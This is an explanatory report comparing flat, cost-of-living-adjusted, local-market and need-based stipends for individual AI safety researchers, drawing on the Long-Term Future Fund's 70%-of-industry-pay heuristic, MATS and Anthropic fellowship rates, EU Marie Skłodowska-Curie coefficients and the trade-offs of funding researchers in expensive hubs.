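# Cost-of-living-adjusted and flat stipends in AI safety grants to individuals

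## What are the ways to set a stipend for people who live in different places?

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Many researchers work for companies, universities or non-profit institutes, but some work independently, and charitable funders pay them directly through grants. The stipend is the part of a grant that covers a person's time and living costs, not computing power, travel or other expenses. For years the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported grantmaker that announced its closure in 2026, was a main source of these grants. Recipients lived in places with very different prices and wages, so a funder had to decide whether a researcher in Warsaw should get as much as one in San Francisco, and if not, how much less.

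Ordinary employers set pay with a salary scale, and their staff mostly live within reach of a few offices. Individual grantees have no such scale, and usually propose a sum themselves. In *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, a checklist from the Centre for Effective Altruism (a charity that supports the effective altruism movement), Wise (2022) observed that some applicants ask for more than makes sense and others are too frugal.

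The stipend also has to cover costs that salaried workers rarely pay directly. Self-employed people pay both the employer's and the employee's social contributions, so Wise warned grantees to expect significantly higher taxes than an employee would pay. Grantees in countries without national health care may also need to buy health insurance. Wise also lists disability insurance, a laptop, a standing desk, loan repayments, and a margin for medical bills or car repairs. One applicant commented on Wise's post that they had based their budget on six months of past spending and forgotten about tax.

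An $84,000 grant is worth less than an $84,000 salary, and the difference depends on the country. Suppose two researchers each receive $84,000 and live in cities with identical prices, but tax and contributions take 25% of the grant in one city and 40% in the other. One researcher keeps $63,000 and the other keeps $50,400. A funder who adjusts only for prices would give both the same amount. To account for tax as well, the funder would have to work from take-home pay, which means understanding the tax rules of every country where a grantee lives.

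### Four rules and a worked example

Four rules cover most of the options, and each makes a different thing equal between recipients:

- A flat stipend is the same amount, in one currency, for the same work wherever the recipient lives. It equalises dollars.
- A cost-of-living-adjusted stipend is a base amount multiplied by a local price index. It equalises purchasing power, so that recipients can buy about the same amount everywhere.
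- A local market rate follows what similar work earns where the recipient lives. If the funder pays everyone the same fraction of that figure, it equalises sacrifice: each person gives up the same share of a local salary.
- Need-based pay depends on personal circumstances, such as dependants or savings, as well as on place. It aims at equal welfare, on the assumption that a given sum does more good to someone who has less money or more people to support.

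The need-based rule is the only one of the four without a simple formula. The funder must decide which needs count and then ask applicants about them.

A hypothetical case shows how much the other three methods differ. A researcher could earn $180,000 a year in industry in the San Francisco Bay Area, or $60,000 in a cheaper city where prices are 45% as high. The flat stipend is $84,000. The price-adjusted stipend starts from a Bay Area base of $126,000. The local market stipend is 70% of what the researcher could earn in each place, the fraction the Long-Term Future Fund used as a rule of thumb. Dividing the cheaper city's amounts by 0.45 converts them to Bay Area purchasing power.

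| Rule (hypothetical amounts) | Bay Area | Cheaper city | Cheaper city, in Bay Area purchasing power | Share of local industry pay, Bay Area / cheaper city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $84,000 | $84,000 | $186,667 | 47% / 140% |
| Cost-of-living-adjusted | $126,000 | $56,700 | $126,000 | 70% / 94.5% |
| 70% of local industry pay | $126,000 | $42,000 | $93,333 | 70% / 70% |

The last two rules both set lower stipends in cheaper places, but in this case they differ by $14,700 a year for the same person in the same city. They give the same stipend only where wages and prices fall in the same proportion. Here prices fall to 45% of the Bay Area level and wages fall to 33%, so a researcher on the local market rate can buy less than a colleague in the Bay Area. If the local job paid $90,000 and prices were unchanged, the local market rate would be 70% of that, or $63,000, and would be the higher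 of the two stipends.

The flat stipend varies the most relative to local industry salaries. It is less than half of an industry salary in the Bay Area and 40% more than one in the cheaper city. A funder with one grantee in each place would spend $168,000 in total under either the flat rule or the local market rule, and $182,700 under the price-adjusted rule.

The purchasing-power column is accurate only if the researcher buys everything at local prices. The cost of rent and restaurant meals mostly follows local prices, but the cost of laptops, flights to conferences and payments on a foreign student loan does not. A $2,000 laptop takes 1.6% of a $126,000 stipend and 3.5% of a $56,700 one, although the two stipends have the same purchasing power on paper. A full price adjustment therefore somewhat underpays people in cheaper places, unless the grant covers equipment and travel separately.

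### The rules in use outside AI safety

The US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship pays the same flat stipend at every campus. For the competition that closed in October 2026, NSF offers about 1,500 new fellows $37,000 a year for three years, plus $16,000 a year to the university in place of tuition and fees. A fellow can transfer universities after the first year and keep the fellowship, so someone who moves from a small college town to Manhattan still gets $37,000 a year. These fellows all study in the United States or its territories, so prices vary much less than they would for an international funder.

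The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions fund doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers at host institutions, mostly in Europe. They adjust for cost of living by multiplying a base living allowance by a coefficient for the host institution's country. NKS MSC's *Finanzmanagement in den Marie-Skłodowska-Curie-Maßnahmen im EU-Rahmenprogramm Horizont Europa* (2026), a guide from Germany's national contact point for the scheme, lists the 2026–2027 base for a postdoctoral fellow as €6,350 a month. Germany's coefficient of 101.5% raises that to €6,445. The European Commission's *Decision of XXX amending Decision of 11 March 2021* gives the purpose as "equal treatment of, and purchasing power parity for, researchers".

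A November 2025 draft of the European Commission's work programme lists coefficients for well over a hundred countries, including 100% for Belgium and Luxembourg, 70% for Bulgaria, 143.5% for the United Kingdom and 149.1% for the United States. At those draft rates, a postdoctoral fellow's allowance would be €4,445 a month in Bulgaria and about €9,470 in the United States, where some fellows spend the first part of a two-part fellowship. The British coefficient has changed little from the 141.7% that UKRO (2023), the UK Research Office, gave for the 2023–2025 programme.

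Anyone copying this system must choose a price index, and the EU's choice has some odd results. The Commission takes its coefficients from those it uses to adjust EU officials' pay by duty station. In the draft list, India's coefficient is 95.2%, slightly above Spain's 94.2%. That may be right for an official posted to Delhi who wants to live much as in Brussels, but it seems too high for an Indian researcher who pays local rents and prices. The list also seems to have a floor of 70%, because 21 countries are at exactly that level and none is lower, whereas the EU's staff coefficient for Bulgaria from July 2025 is 66.1.

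National figures also average out cost differences between cities. The same staff table lists 102.7 for Germany and 112.0 for Munich, but a Marie Curie fellow in Munich gets the German coefficient. A review for the European Commission found that some host organisations had to top up the EU money to offer competitive pay, particularly in the most expensive regions, and attributed this mainly to relocation and rental costs. AI safety researchers cluster in cities like London and San Francisco, so an AI safety funder would need city-level figures more than the Commission does.

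Fellows also receive a mobility allowance of €710 a month, and those who are married, are in an equivalent legal partnership or have children in their care receive a further €660. The country coefficient applies to neither allowance, according to NKS MSC. On the draft coefficients, the mobility allowance adds 16% to the living allowance in Bulgaria and 7.5% in the United States, so the total package is slightly more generous to fellows in cheaper countries than the coefficient alone would make it.

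The family allowance is the closest thing to need-based pay in any of these schemes, and the Commission based its size on a survey. Fellows with families reported an average shortfall of €210 a month, compared with €50 for fellows without families. The review recommended raising the allowance by the difference, €160. Fellows with disabilities can receive a further allowance of €3,000 to €60,000 for equipment and services they need to take part. The scheme does not take savings or a partner's income into account. It covers only needs that a host institution can check from a document, and a small funder would probably have to do the same.

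The closest example of a local market rate is Choose Europe for Science, a newer part of the same programme. The EU pays for the first two or three years of a fellowship at the coefficient-adjusted rate, and the host institution pays for the next two. Under the draft programme, the host may then change the salary, as long as it stays "attractive and competitive at national level". A researcher's pay could therefore change from a cost-of-living rate to a local market rate while they live in the same place.

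All of these EU amounts include income tax and both the employer's and the employee's social contributions. Hosts must normally give fellows an employment contract. Where national rules make that impossible, the living allowance is halved to €3,175 before the coefficient, and the host must still provide minimum cover for sickness, parenthood, invalidity and accidents at work. The full allowance of €6,350 is therefore a poor guide to what an independent grantee should be paid.

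The Centre for Effective Altruism has adjusted pay for community builders, who organise local effective altruism groups, for the local cost of living. In 2022 it reportedly raised its San Francisco baseline from $70,000 to $90,000 a year and continued to pay less in cheaper places.

### What AI safety fellowships pay in 2026

Two large fellowships that now pay many newcomers to the field treat location differently. One of them, MATS, a research training programme based in Berkeley and London, pays a flat stipend. In summer 2026 it paid $15,000 for twelve weeks, or $1,250 a week, whether the fellow worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely. The autumn cohort received $5,000 a month. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives a higher rate of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full twelve weeks, with no separate rate for London. MATS counts this as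 $6,400 a month, rising to $7,680 for fellows who stay on for a further six or twelve months. Fellows may owe tax on the stipend, depending on where they are resident.

MATS adds housing, travel, and weekday lunch and dinner to its flat stipend. Rent is the largest cost for most people in Berkeley or London, but a fellow whose housing comes with the programme is not affected by the difference in rent between the two cities. The value of this in-kind support changes with local prices even though the cash is flat. Adjusting the cash would matter little between these two cities anyway, because British prices are 96% of American ones under the EU's draft coefficients. The flat rate matters more for remote fellows. By the same coefficients, $15,000 in Poland buys about as much as $28,900 in the United States.

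The Anthropic Fellows Program, in which outside researchers work for four months with mentors from the AI company Anthropic, sets a separate stipend for each country. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in the United Kingdom and C$4,300 in Canada. Benefits also vary by country. Fellows had to live in one of those three countries and have the right to work there.

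The three stipends differ in value. At $1.33 to the pound and C$1.39 to the US dollar, both chosen here for illustration, the British stipend of £2,310 comes to about $3,070 and the Canadian one to about $3,090, each roughly 80% of the American $3,850. A price index would not put the British and Canadian stipends so close together. The EU's draft coefficients, for example, would put a British fellow at 96% of the American rate and a Canadian at 71%. Local salaries seem a likelier basis, although Anthropic gives no reason in the listing. Within each country the stipend is flat, so a remote fellow in Ohio receives the same amount as one in Berkeley.

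The cash stipend depends more on whether the offer comes from Anthropic or MATS than on where the fellow lives. Anthropic pays a fellow in Berkeley 2.4 times as much cash per week as MATS does, though MATS also provides housing and meals. Anthropic pays fellows in London about 20% less than those in Berkeley.

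## How did the Long-Term Future Fund decide what to pay people in different places?

The Long-Term Future Fund opened in 2017 as one of a group of donor-supported funds now run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. EA Funds, which manages the group, says the fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total. It covered pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects, but in its last years it worked mostly on AI risk. Its handful of managers mostly had other jobs. Between March 2022 and March 2023 they funded 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of about $34,600, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023).

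Each application had a lead manager, who scored it from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own scores, and an application passed if the average cleared the funding bar, which stood between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and rose to 2.9 in 2023. The lead manager largely decided how much to pay each person who passed.

### Seventy per cent of local industry pay

The fullest public account of how managers chose an amount is an appendix to the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *April 2023*. Caleb Parikh, then director of EA Funds, wrote the appendix at the request of the fund's legal team. A relatively common procedure, for an applicant whom the manager already wanted to fund, went like this:

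1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to do the funded work.
2. Compare the amount requested with 70% of that estimate.
3. If the two are close, grant the request.
4. If they are far apart, consider raising or lowering the amount, taking into account things like the applicant's track record.

The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the figure. Parikh called the 70% a heuristic, used especially for new and unproven grantees, and warned that managers sometimes disagreed about how much to offer.

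This is a local market rule. Location affects the stipend through wages in the first step, and no step uses a price index. The fund used wages from the place where the work would happen, so a researcher from Warsaw who planned to spend the year in Berkeley had a Berkeley benchmark. Parikh did not name a salary survey for the estimate, so a manager in California would have had to look up or guess what a machine learning engineer earns in Buenos Aires.

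In the fourth step, managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Suppose two people in the same city could each earn $100,000 in industry, which makes the benchmark $70,000. If one asks for $90,000 and the other for $50,000, the first will probably get about $70,000, and the second may well get $50,000. Wise observed that some applicants are too frugal, and those applicants could not count on the fund to raise their requests.

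Parikh explained the discount by saying that the fund wanted to pay people fairly and let them move into useful work without a huge sacrifice, but also to save money and discourage grifters. Oliver Habryka, another manager, described the same anchor as "industry stipend minus 30%". Habryka wanted a fairly objective standard that applicants could work out for themselves, without a long negotiation. Talented people would go into industry if stipends were too low, while stipends that were too high would attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get away without much visible progress.

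Most of this explains why the fund paid less than industry and has little to do with where people live, but the worry about grifters is relevant to location. Where a flat stipend exceeds the local industry salary, as in the earlier example, someone with no interest in AI safety has a good financial reason to apply. Tying the stipend to local wages removes that incentive everywhere, provided the manager's estimate is right.

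Parikh also defended the fund against the opposite complaint, that its grants were large by charity standards. Many grantees could easily work in big technology companies or finance, and some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. Parikh's impression was that the grants were no larger than comparable salaries at established AI safety organisations, and probably smaller.

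How generous 70% was depends on what it had to cover. Habryka thought self-employed people should get roughly 20% to 40% more than employees to cover their extra costs. Parikh acknowledged that grants came without an employer's benefits, but the procedure has no step that adds money to replace them. For someone with a $100,000 industry salary, 70% is $70,000, and a 20% to 40% supplement would raise that to between $84,000 and $98,000. Without the supplement, by Habryka's estimate, the $70,000 grant is worth about as much as an employee's salary of $50,000 to $58,000. Managers may have handled the missing benefits differently from grant to grant.

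Tax widened the range further. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public that December, staff said that many grantees paid tax on their grants. A grantee who had been living in Brazil then described hiring a lawyer and learning that the grant was tax-exempt there. The fund offered tax advice for the United States and the United Kingdom at the time, so grantees elsewhere had to find out for themselves how much of their stipend they would keep.

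Habryka set out these principles to explain one unusually large stipend, $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner. If that was 70% of an industry salary, the salary would be about $314,000, or roughly $224,000 to $262,000 if the stipend includes the supplement for self-employment. By then, Habryka was having doubts about the whole approach. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the field, had collapsed in November 2022, and many good projects could no longer pay what they used to. Habryka thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talent, but had not decided.

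### Cost of living as a matter of judgement

Fund managers gave some weight to local prices, at their discretion. A temporary guest manager told prospective applicants on the online forum LessWrong that the fund sometimes moved to full market pay after a successful first grant, but that 70% of market pay was the norm. The factors in that decision included the quality of the research and whether the person needed the money, taking into account their local cost of living and whether they had a family.

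The size of the industry salary also mattered. The guest manager thought the fund would probably not pay a full 70% to someone who could earn $300,000, but that it could be reasonable to pay 100% or more to someone whose alternative was $50,000.

That last adjustment probably mattered more for people in low-wage countries than any explicit allowance for prices. Under a strict 70% rule, the hypothetical researcher in the previous section would receive three times as much in the Bay Area as in the cheaper city. If a manager paid the full local salary of $60,000 in the cheaper city, the ratio would fall to about two to one, and the researcher could buy slightly more there than with the $126,000 stipend in the Bay Area. A manager could thus undo most of the effect of low local wages without looking at a price index, but we don't know how often managers did so.

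The fund does not seem to have ever published a location multiplier. Parikh's appendix does not include one, and none came up in the 2020 question session. One manager in that session, apparently Adam Gleave, did discuss need, writing that some people are happy living on meal-replacement drinks and working on a laptop in bed, while others would burn out quickly or have dependants to support.

The same manager had a rule for people who already had a badly paid job in the field. If the fund would happily pay someone $Y a year to do the work independently, and their employer paid $X, the fund should be willing to pay the difference, provided the applicant had a good plan for the money. The manager had academics in mind, especially outside the United States. Location affects these grants in nearly the opposite way to the 70% heuristic. If $Y is $70,000, a postdoctoral researcher earning $30,000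 in one country gets a $40,000 supplement and one earning $55,000 in another gets $15,000, so both end up with $70,000. The manager's answer doesn't rule out choosing a lower $Y in a cheaper country.

Earlier still, in its April round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended exactly $30,000 for each of six individuals. One was a doctoral student who wanted to be free of teaching for a term or more, and another had been chief technology officer of a software company. These two are very unlikely to have had the same industry salary. The fund seems more likely to have used a standard sum than to have calculated an amount for each person, though the six applicants may have happened to ask for the same amount.

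The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community, had similar problems. A reader asked its managers why some individuals received more than $50,000 for a few months while others received far less for a year. One manager cited part-time work, differences in experience, and "location-dependent cost of living". The manager also conceded that inconsistent grant sizes were a known weakness, which the fund hoped to fix with some kind of compensation policy. In the meantime, grantees who felt underpaid could ask for more. The manager could recall only one who had, and the fund quickly agreed that the original grant was too small and made a second one.

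The fund does not seem to have published the compensation policy. Parikh's appendix is the closest substitute, since Habryka referred readers to it for how EA Funds in general set stipends. The appendix gives managers a common starting point but lets them depart from it for reasons that outsiders cannot check.

### Industry or academia?

When the payout report appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader questioned the benchmark, asking why the fund didn't pay individual grantees roughly what they would earn in academia, since most seemed to be doing academic research. One reply was that much of professors' compensation is prestige and tenure, whereas the fund could offer only money, which made it more like a company.

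The discussion then turned to the University of California's salary scale. The person who had brought up prestige looked up a computer science professor at Berkeley, the first one they tried, and found that the professor earned more than $300,000 before any outside consulting. A fund manager replied that famous professors were a poor comparison because most grantees were at the level of a graduate student, a postdoctoral researcher or an early-career professor.

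Another commenter pointed out that the scale covers all ten campuses of the university, most of them in places that are cheap by Bay Area standards, so salaries at Berkeley would be a better guide. The commenter could not easily find a table for Berkeley alone. Applied as written, the university-wide scale would have given the fund a flat rate for all of California.

The manager in the 2020 session said that academic jobs outside the United States often pay badly. If that is right, an academic benchmark might have lowered stipends there a good deal. It would also have been easier to check, because many public universities publish their salary scales. The fund seems to have kept the industry benchmark.

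### What the grants show

Few of the public grant descriptions name a place. The table shows four that do, from the list that Bergal and colleagues published, and two of the fictional examples that the Long-Term Future Fund wrote to show donors what it might support. The last column gives the industry salary of which each grant would be exactly 70%, with nothing added for self-employment.

| Grant | Amount | Per month | Industry salary if the grant is 70% |
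|---|---|---|---|
| Study and research, and starting a local group, Buenos Aires, 6 months | $6,000 | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| Setting up student AI safety groups, Sweden, 4 months | $10,000 | $2,500 | $43,000 |
| Community building, Canada, 3 months | $17,000 | $5,667 | $97,000 |
| Research after the MATS programme, London, 4 months | $32,000 | $8,000 | $137,000 |
| Fictional: theoretical computer science PhD, low-cost area, 1 year | $55,000 | $4,583 | $79,000 |
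| Fictional: machine learning PhD, no place given, 1 year | $120,000 | $10,000 | $171,000 |

The London grant paid eight times as much per month as the one in Buenos Aires. Prices cannot explain all of that gap, because the European Union's draft coefficients for the United States and Bulgaria differ by a factor of only about two. Local wages could explain more of it. But the grants differ in so many other ways that the table is weak evidence of how much location affected what the fund paid.

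Four months earlier, the recipient in Sweden had received $14,600 for three months to set up a course for new researchers, nearly twice as much per month as the later grant. The project had changed, and perhaps the hours or expenses had too. The later grant's description mentions an eventual retreat and does not specify full-time work. The Buenos Aires grantee planned to work full time, so short hours do not explain that figure. A modest request might explain it, because managers were reluctant to give more than applicants asked for.

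The London grantee's $8,000 a month may reflect experience and programme as well as location. At least four other grants in the list come to exactly the same monthly amount, although their descriptions don't mention a city. Two of them went to people continuing work they had begun at MATS, for three months and for six. So $8,000 seems to have been a common rate for researchers at that stage, and the London grantee might have received the same in Berkeley or Prague. Part-time pay was not always low either, as one nine-month part-time stipend was $62,040, or about $6,900 a month.

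The fictional pair is a little more informative, because both people have doctorates and both stipends last a year. The fund's managers built these examples by blending real applications, and they thought "low cost-of-living" worth including in a one-line description of the $55,000 grant. But machine learning pays better in industry than theoretical computer science, so the 70% heuristic would give the two people different stipends even if they lived in the same place. Another fictional grant pays a computer science PhD $85,000 for a year, with no location given.

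The fund did not publish what each applicant asked for or what the manager thought the applicant could earn in industry, and an outsider would need both to isolate the effect of location on pay.

### Closure and successors

On 11 August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they were stepping back and closing it. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that other funders now ran large programmes for the same kind of work, and that the managers had other projects that seemed more valuable. Legal friction was another reason, as grants to individuals were among the kinds that took a disproportionate amount of time and created risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

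The managers set aside about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, for existing applications and other projects within the fund's scope, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team at EA Funds.

None of the successors seems to have published a stipend rule. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000 for both individuals and organisations, but does not say how much of a grant a person may take as pay. The same grantmaking team set up the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund and planned at its launch to take "a similar approach" with a focus on AI. That may well include the 70% heuristic, but as far as is publicly known, the fund has not committed to it.

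A common rule on pay would be harder to apply at Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs, because its evaluators rank projects and its funders decide whose rankings to follow. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the rest. A researcher's total depends on the most generous funder, who may not consider local prices.

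Location can also decide whether someone on the platform gets any money. Anyone may apply, but Habryka warned that sending grants to Russia or India is nearly impossible. A researcher in India asked whether a contract for research services would avoid the country's restrictions on foreign donations, and Habryka promised to look into it.

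## Does location-based pay draw researchers to expensive hubs, and is that worth the money?

A stipend rule gives people a financial reason to move if the stipend buys more in one place than in another. Suppose the hypothetical researcher from earlier is considering a move to the Bay Area from the cheaper city, where prices are 45% of the Bay Area's. Under the flat rule, the stipend stays at $84,000 while prices more than double, so the researcher's purchasing power falls by 55%. Under price adjustment, purchasing power stays the same. If the stipend is set at 70% of local industry pay, it triples from $42,000 to $126,000, and the researcher can buy 35% more after the move.

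In this example, the local market rate favours the Bay Area only because the industry salary in the cheaper city, $60,000, is below $81,000, which is 45% of the Bay Area's $180,000. If the local job paid $90,000, moving to the Bay Area would cut the researcher's purchasing power by 10%. A funder using the 70% heuristic would have to compare wages and prices in each city to know which cities its stipends favoured.

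Price adjustment isn't quite neutral either, because people don't spend all their money locally. Suppose the researcher spends $40,000 a year in the cheaper city and would need about $89,000 to live the same way in the Bay Area. Ignoring tax, the price-adjusted stipend leaves $16,700 to spare in the cheaper city and about $37,100 in the Bay Area. Someone who saves the leftover money, donates it or pays off a student loan with it is more than $20,000 a year better off after moving. Under the flat rule, the same person has $44,000 to spare in the cheaper city and is about $4,900 short in the Bay Area.

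Any location-based rule also gives applicants a reason to misreport where they will work. A researcher who collected the Bay Area stipend of $126,000 but worked from the cheaper city would have the buying power of $280,000 in the Bay Area. The Long-Term Future Fund based its estimate on where an applicant planned to work, which could later change.

### Do researchers follow the money?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of AI safety stipends on where people live. A good study would track where both funded and rejected applicants lived before and after the funding decision, and would separate the stipend's effect from that of the jobs, mentors and friends that also draw people to a city.

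The closest evidence comes from MATS, a training programme in Berkeley and London. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. The summer 2023 stipend was $4,800 a month, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket et al., 2024) reports that MATS cut its rate from $40 an hour to $30 for winter 2023–24, based on alumni feedback. That programme still had 63 participants.

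So cash was probably not the main attraction for many of these people. But the survey covered only those who came, so it missed anyone who turned down a place because of money. Respondents may also have overstated, in hindsight, their willingness to work for nothing. MATS provided housing and food, and its main programme lasted only a few months. An independent grantee in Berkeley may have to pay a year's rent, so their decision to move is likely to depend more on the stipend.

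When surveyed, 49% of the MATS alumni were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The published results don't show where they were living. MATS also ran a four-month extension in spring 2024 for 36 scholars, who worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely, and reported that 75% of them published something. Even a breakdown by location would be hard to interpret, because the strongest scholars may have preferred one of the cities.

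One survey of the effective altruism community estimated that between one in seven and one in five members lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, and the share living elsewhere appeared to be growing. Many members don't work on AI safety, and the figures don't show who moved or why, but they suggest that a funder who supported only people in these hubs would miss most of the community.

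### What a fixed budget buys

The table shows how many people a funder could support for one year with $504,000, using the same hypothetical stipends as before.

| Rule | Researchers funded in the Bay Area | Researchers funded in the cheaper city | Cost of one Bay Area researcher relative to one in the cheaper city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Cost-of-living-adjusted | 4 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
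| 70% of local industry pay | 4 | 12 | 3 |

The relative gap narrows when a grant covers more than a stipend. In its autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow $8,000 a month for computing power, more than the $5,000 stipend. At that rate, a year of computing costs $96,000 wherever the researcher lives. Adding this to the local market stipends gives $222,000 in the Bay Area and $138,000 in the cheaper city, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 3. Funding people in cheap places therefore saves proportionally more on mathematical or policy work than on large experiments.

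Twelve grants also take more work to evaluate than four. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), Oliver Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. Applicants waited two months on average for an answer. A funder in that position may prefer a few large grants even when smaller ones would do slightly more good per dollar.

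### Dearer applicants face a higher standard

A funder that weighs cost will also be more reluctant to fund someone in an expensive city. One manager at the fund described a habit of comparing each application with a "break-even" grant, one that is only just worth making. If an application costs X times as much, the manager asks whether X break-even grants would do more good. With a break-even grant of $42,000, an applicant who needs $126,000 in the Bay Area has to look better than three such grants together, while an applicant who needs $42,000 in the cheaper city has to look better than only one.

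A lower chance of funding in the expensive city can cancel the incentive to move. Suppose the researcher has a 30% chance of funding in the cheaper city, about the share of applications that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted in the year to March 2023. Moving raises the purchasing power of the local market stipend by 35%, but if it also lowers the chance of getting one below about 22%, the researcher's expected purchasing power is lower than if they stayed.

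It's unclear how much cost mattered in practice. The manager was describing a personal method, and a colleague guessed that managers made explicit cost-benefit calculations for only 5% to 20% of grants. Linchuan Zhang, the "Linch" of Linch and colleagues, said managers disagreed about unusually high stipend requests, among other things. Being in a hub could also help an application. Asked what would help junior applicants in AI governance, Zhang mentioned access to good mentors, partly because people with mentors were less likely to become directionless or depressed.

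### The case for paying for hubs

If the stipend is the only cost, the local market rule is worth using in a hub only if a researcher there does at least three times as much good as one the funder could support in the cheaper city. Under price adjustment, the threshold is about 2.2 times. A researcher could meet either threshold because the hub makes them more productive, or because they were already unusually good and won't live anywhere else.

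The MATS survey gives some support to the productivity argument. Of the alumni who replied, 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One said that being in Berkeley led to connections that helped them refine their ideas. Another joined a shared office in London and got to know people in several organisations there.

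Hubs may help with hiring too. Since attending MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. The programme helped most of them progress, through either skills or credentials employers would recognise.

None of this evidence separates the effect of the city from the effect of the programme. MATS selects its participants and matches them with mentors, neither of which happens for an independent grantee who rents a room in Berkeley. The survey also had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home.

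The benefit also doesn't necessarily require living in a hub all year. These alumni made their contacts during a programme that lasted a few months. If the hypothetical researcher spent three months in the Bay Area and nine in the cheaper city, each at the local market rate, the stipend would come to $63,000, half the cost of a full year in the Bay Area. Flights and a second rent would add to that. But 46% of the alumni said they would benefit from more connections to collaborators, so one visit may not be enough.

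A stronger argument for paying more in expensive hubs is that some researchers are unusually good. Daniel Eth, a fund manager who answered questions alongside Linch and colleagues, guessed that an alignment researcher only just worth funding costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that indefinitely is equivalent to about $1 million up front. Eth thought that a decent number of people were probably worth ten times as much as that researcher, and that a hundred times was rare but imaginable. If that's roughly right, a threefold difference in stipend is small compared with the differences in researchers' value, and a funder should cover Bay Area rent rather than lose an excellent researcher.

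But the same reasoning applies to an excellent researcher the funder has never heard of who lives in a cheap country. It supports spending more on finding good people, and paying the higher living costs of a hub only when a particular person needs to be there.

### The case against

Under price adjustment, the researcher gets $69,300 a year more in the Bay Area than in the cheaper city, but the higher stipend buys no more. Much of the extra money goes on rent. AI safety grantees are far too few to push up Bay Area rents by themselves, but their funders still have to pay the going rate. At Eth's discount rate, the $84,000 annual difference under the local market rule is equivalent to $840,000 up front if the researcher stays indefinitely.

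Funders may also have caused some of the concentration. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, started in Georgia, and the charity evaluator GiveWell started in New York. Both later moved to the Bay Area. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum jokingly called this "funders' effects", but thought AI safety organisations would have good reason to be there anyway because so much AI development happens nearby.

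Some researchers can't move to a hub because they can't get a visa. MATS offers immigration support for its Berkeley office, but an independent grantee may have no institution to sponsor them. Under the local market rule, researchers who can't move miss out on the 35% gain from moving. One response is to open an office in a country that is easier to enter. A project listed under the Long-Term Future Fund on the funding platform Manifund offers free or cheap office space to "frugal" AI safety researchers in Serbia. It advertises a convenient time zone and favourable visa rules, especially for Chinese and Russian citizens.

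Zhang wanted more applications from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe, both for intellectual diversity and because technical talent there might be less tapped. Lower living costs would also let the fund support more projects, an argument Zhang called "fairly naive". People sometimes asked why the fund had supported so few projects from developing countries, and Zhang answered that it received few relevant applications.

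How people heard about the fund may explain part of that. Caleb Parikh looked at about 200 of the top applications and estimated that 50% to 60% of the applicants had found the fund through the effective altruism community, including its forum, events and personal connections. Fewer than 5% had found it by searching online. Another manager, Lawrence Chan, said the fund did little to solicit applications and was limited by the ones it received. Someone with the right skills but no link to the community could easily never have applied.

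When a funder has too few good applications, paying a lower stipend in cheap countries may be a false economy. The hypothetical budget pays for twelve people in the cheaper city at $42,000 each, or 70% of local industry pay, but only if twelve good candidates apply. The flat stipend of $84,000 would probably attract more of them. If fewer than six good candidates would accept $42,000, the funder could support more people by offering $84,000. Zhang's explanation suggests that this could have happened at the Long-Term Future Fund, although better advertising might have been a cheaper remedy.

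### Shared housing in a cheap town

Researchers can also gather somewhere inexpensive. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), which opened in 2018 as the EA Hotel, houses 15 to 20 people in Blackpool, a seaside town four hours from London. Grantees who work on AI safety or other catastrophic risks get a room, vegan food and workspace for between nothing and £900 a month, on a sliding scale. Other guests pay at least £30 a night, so grantees at the top of the scale pay about the market rate. Some grantees also receive a stipend for other living costs, based on their financial situation and the strategic importance of their project.

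The EA Hotel's (CEEALAR's) cost per resident has risen a good deal. In its early days it spent about £6,000 a year on each of roughly 20 residents. CEEALAR later estimated £625 a month, or £7,500 a year. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) gives a full budget of £270,000 for 2026, which would be £13,500 for each of 20 residents. But it also describes a funding gap of £330,000 as about 90% of the budget, which implies around £18,300 each. The 2026 plans included new programmes and building improvements as well as ordinary running costs.

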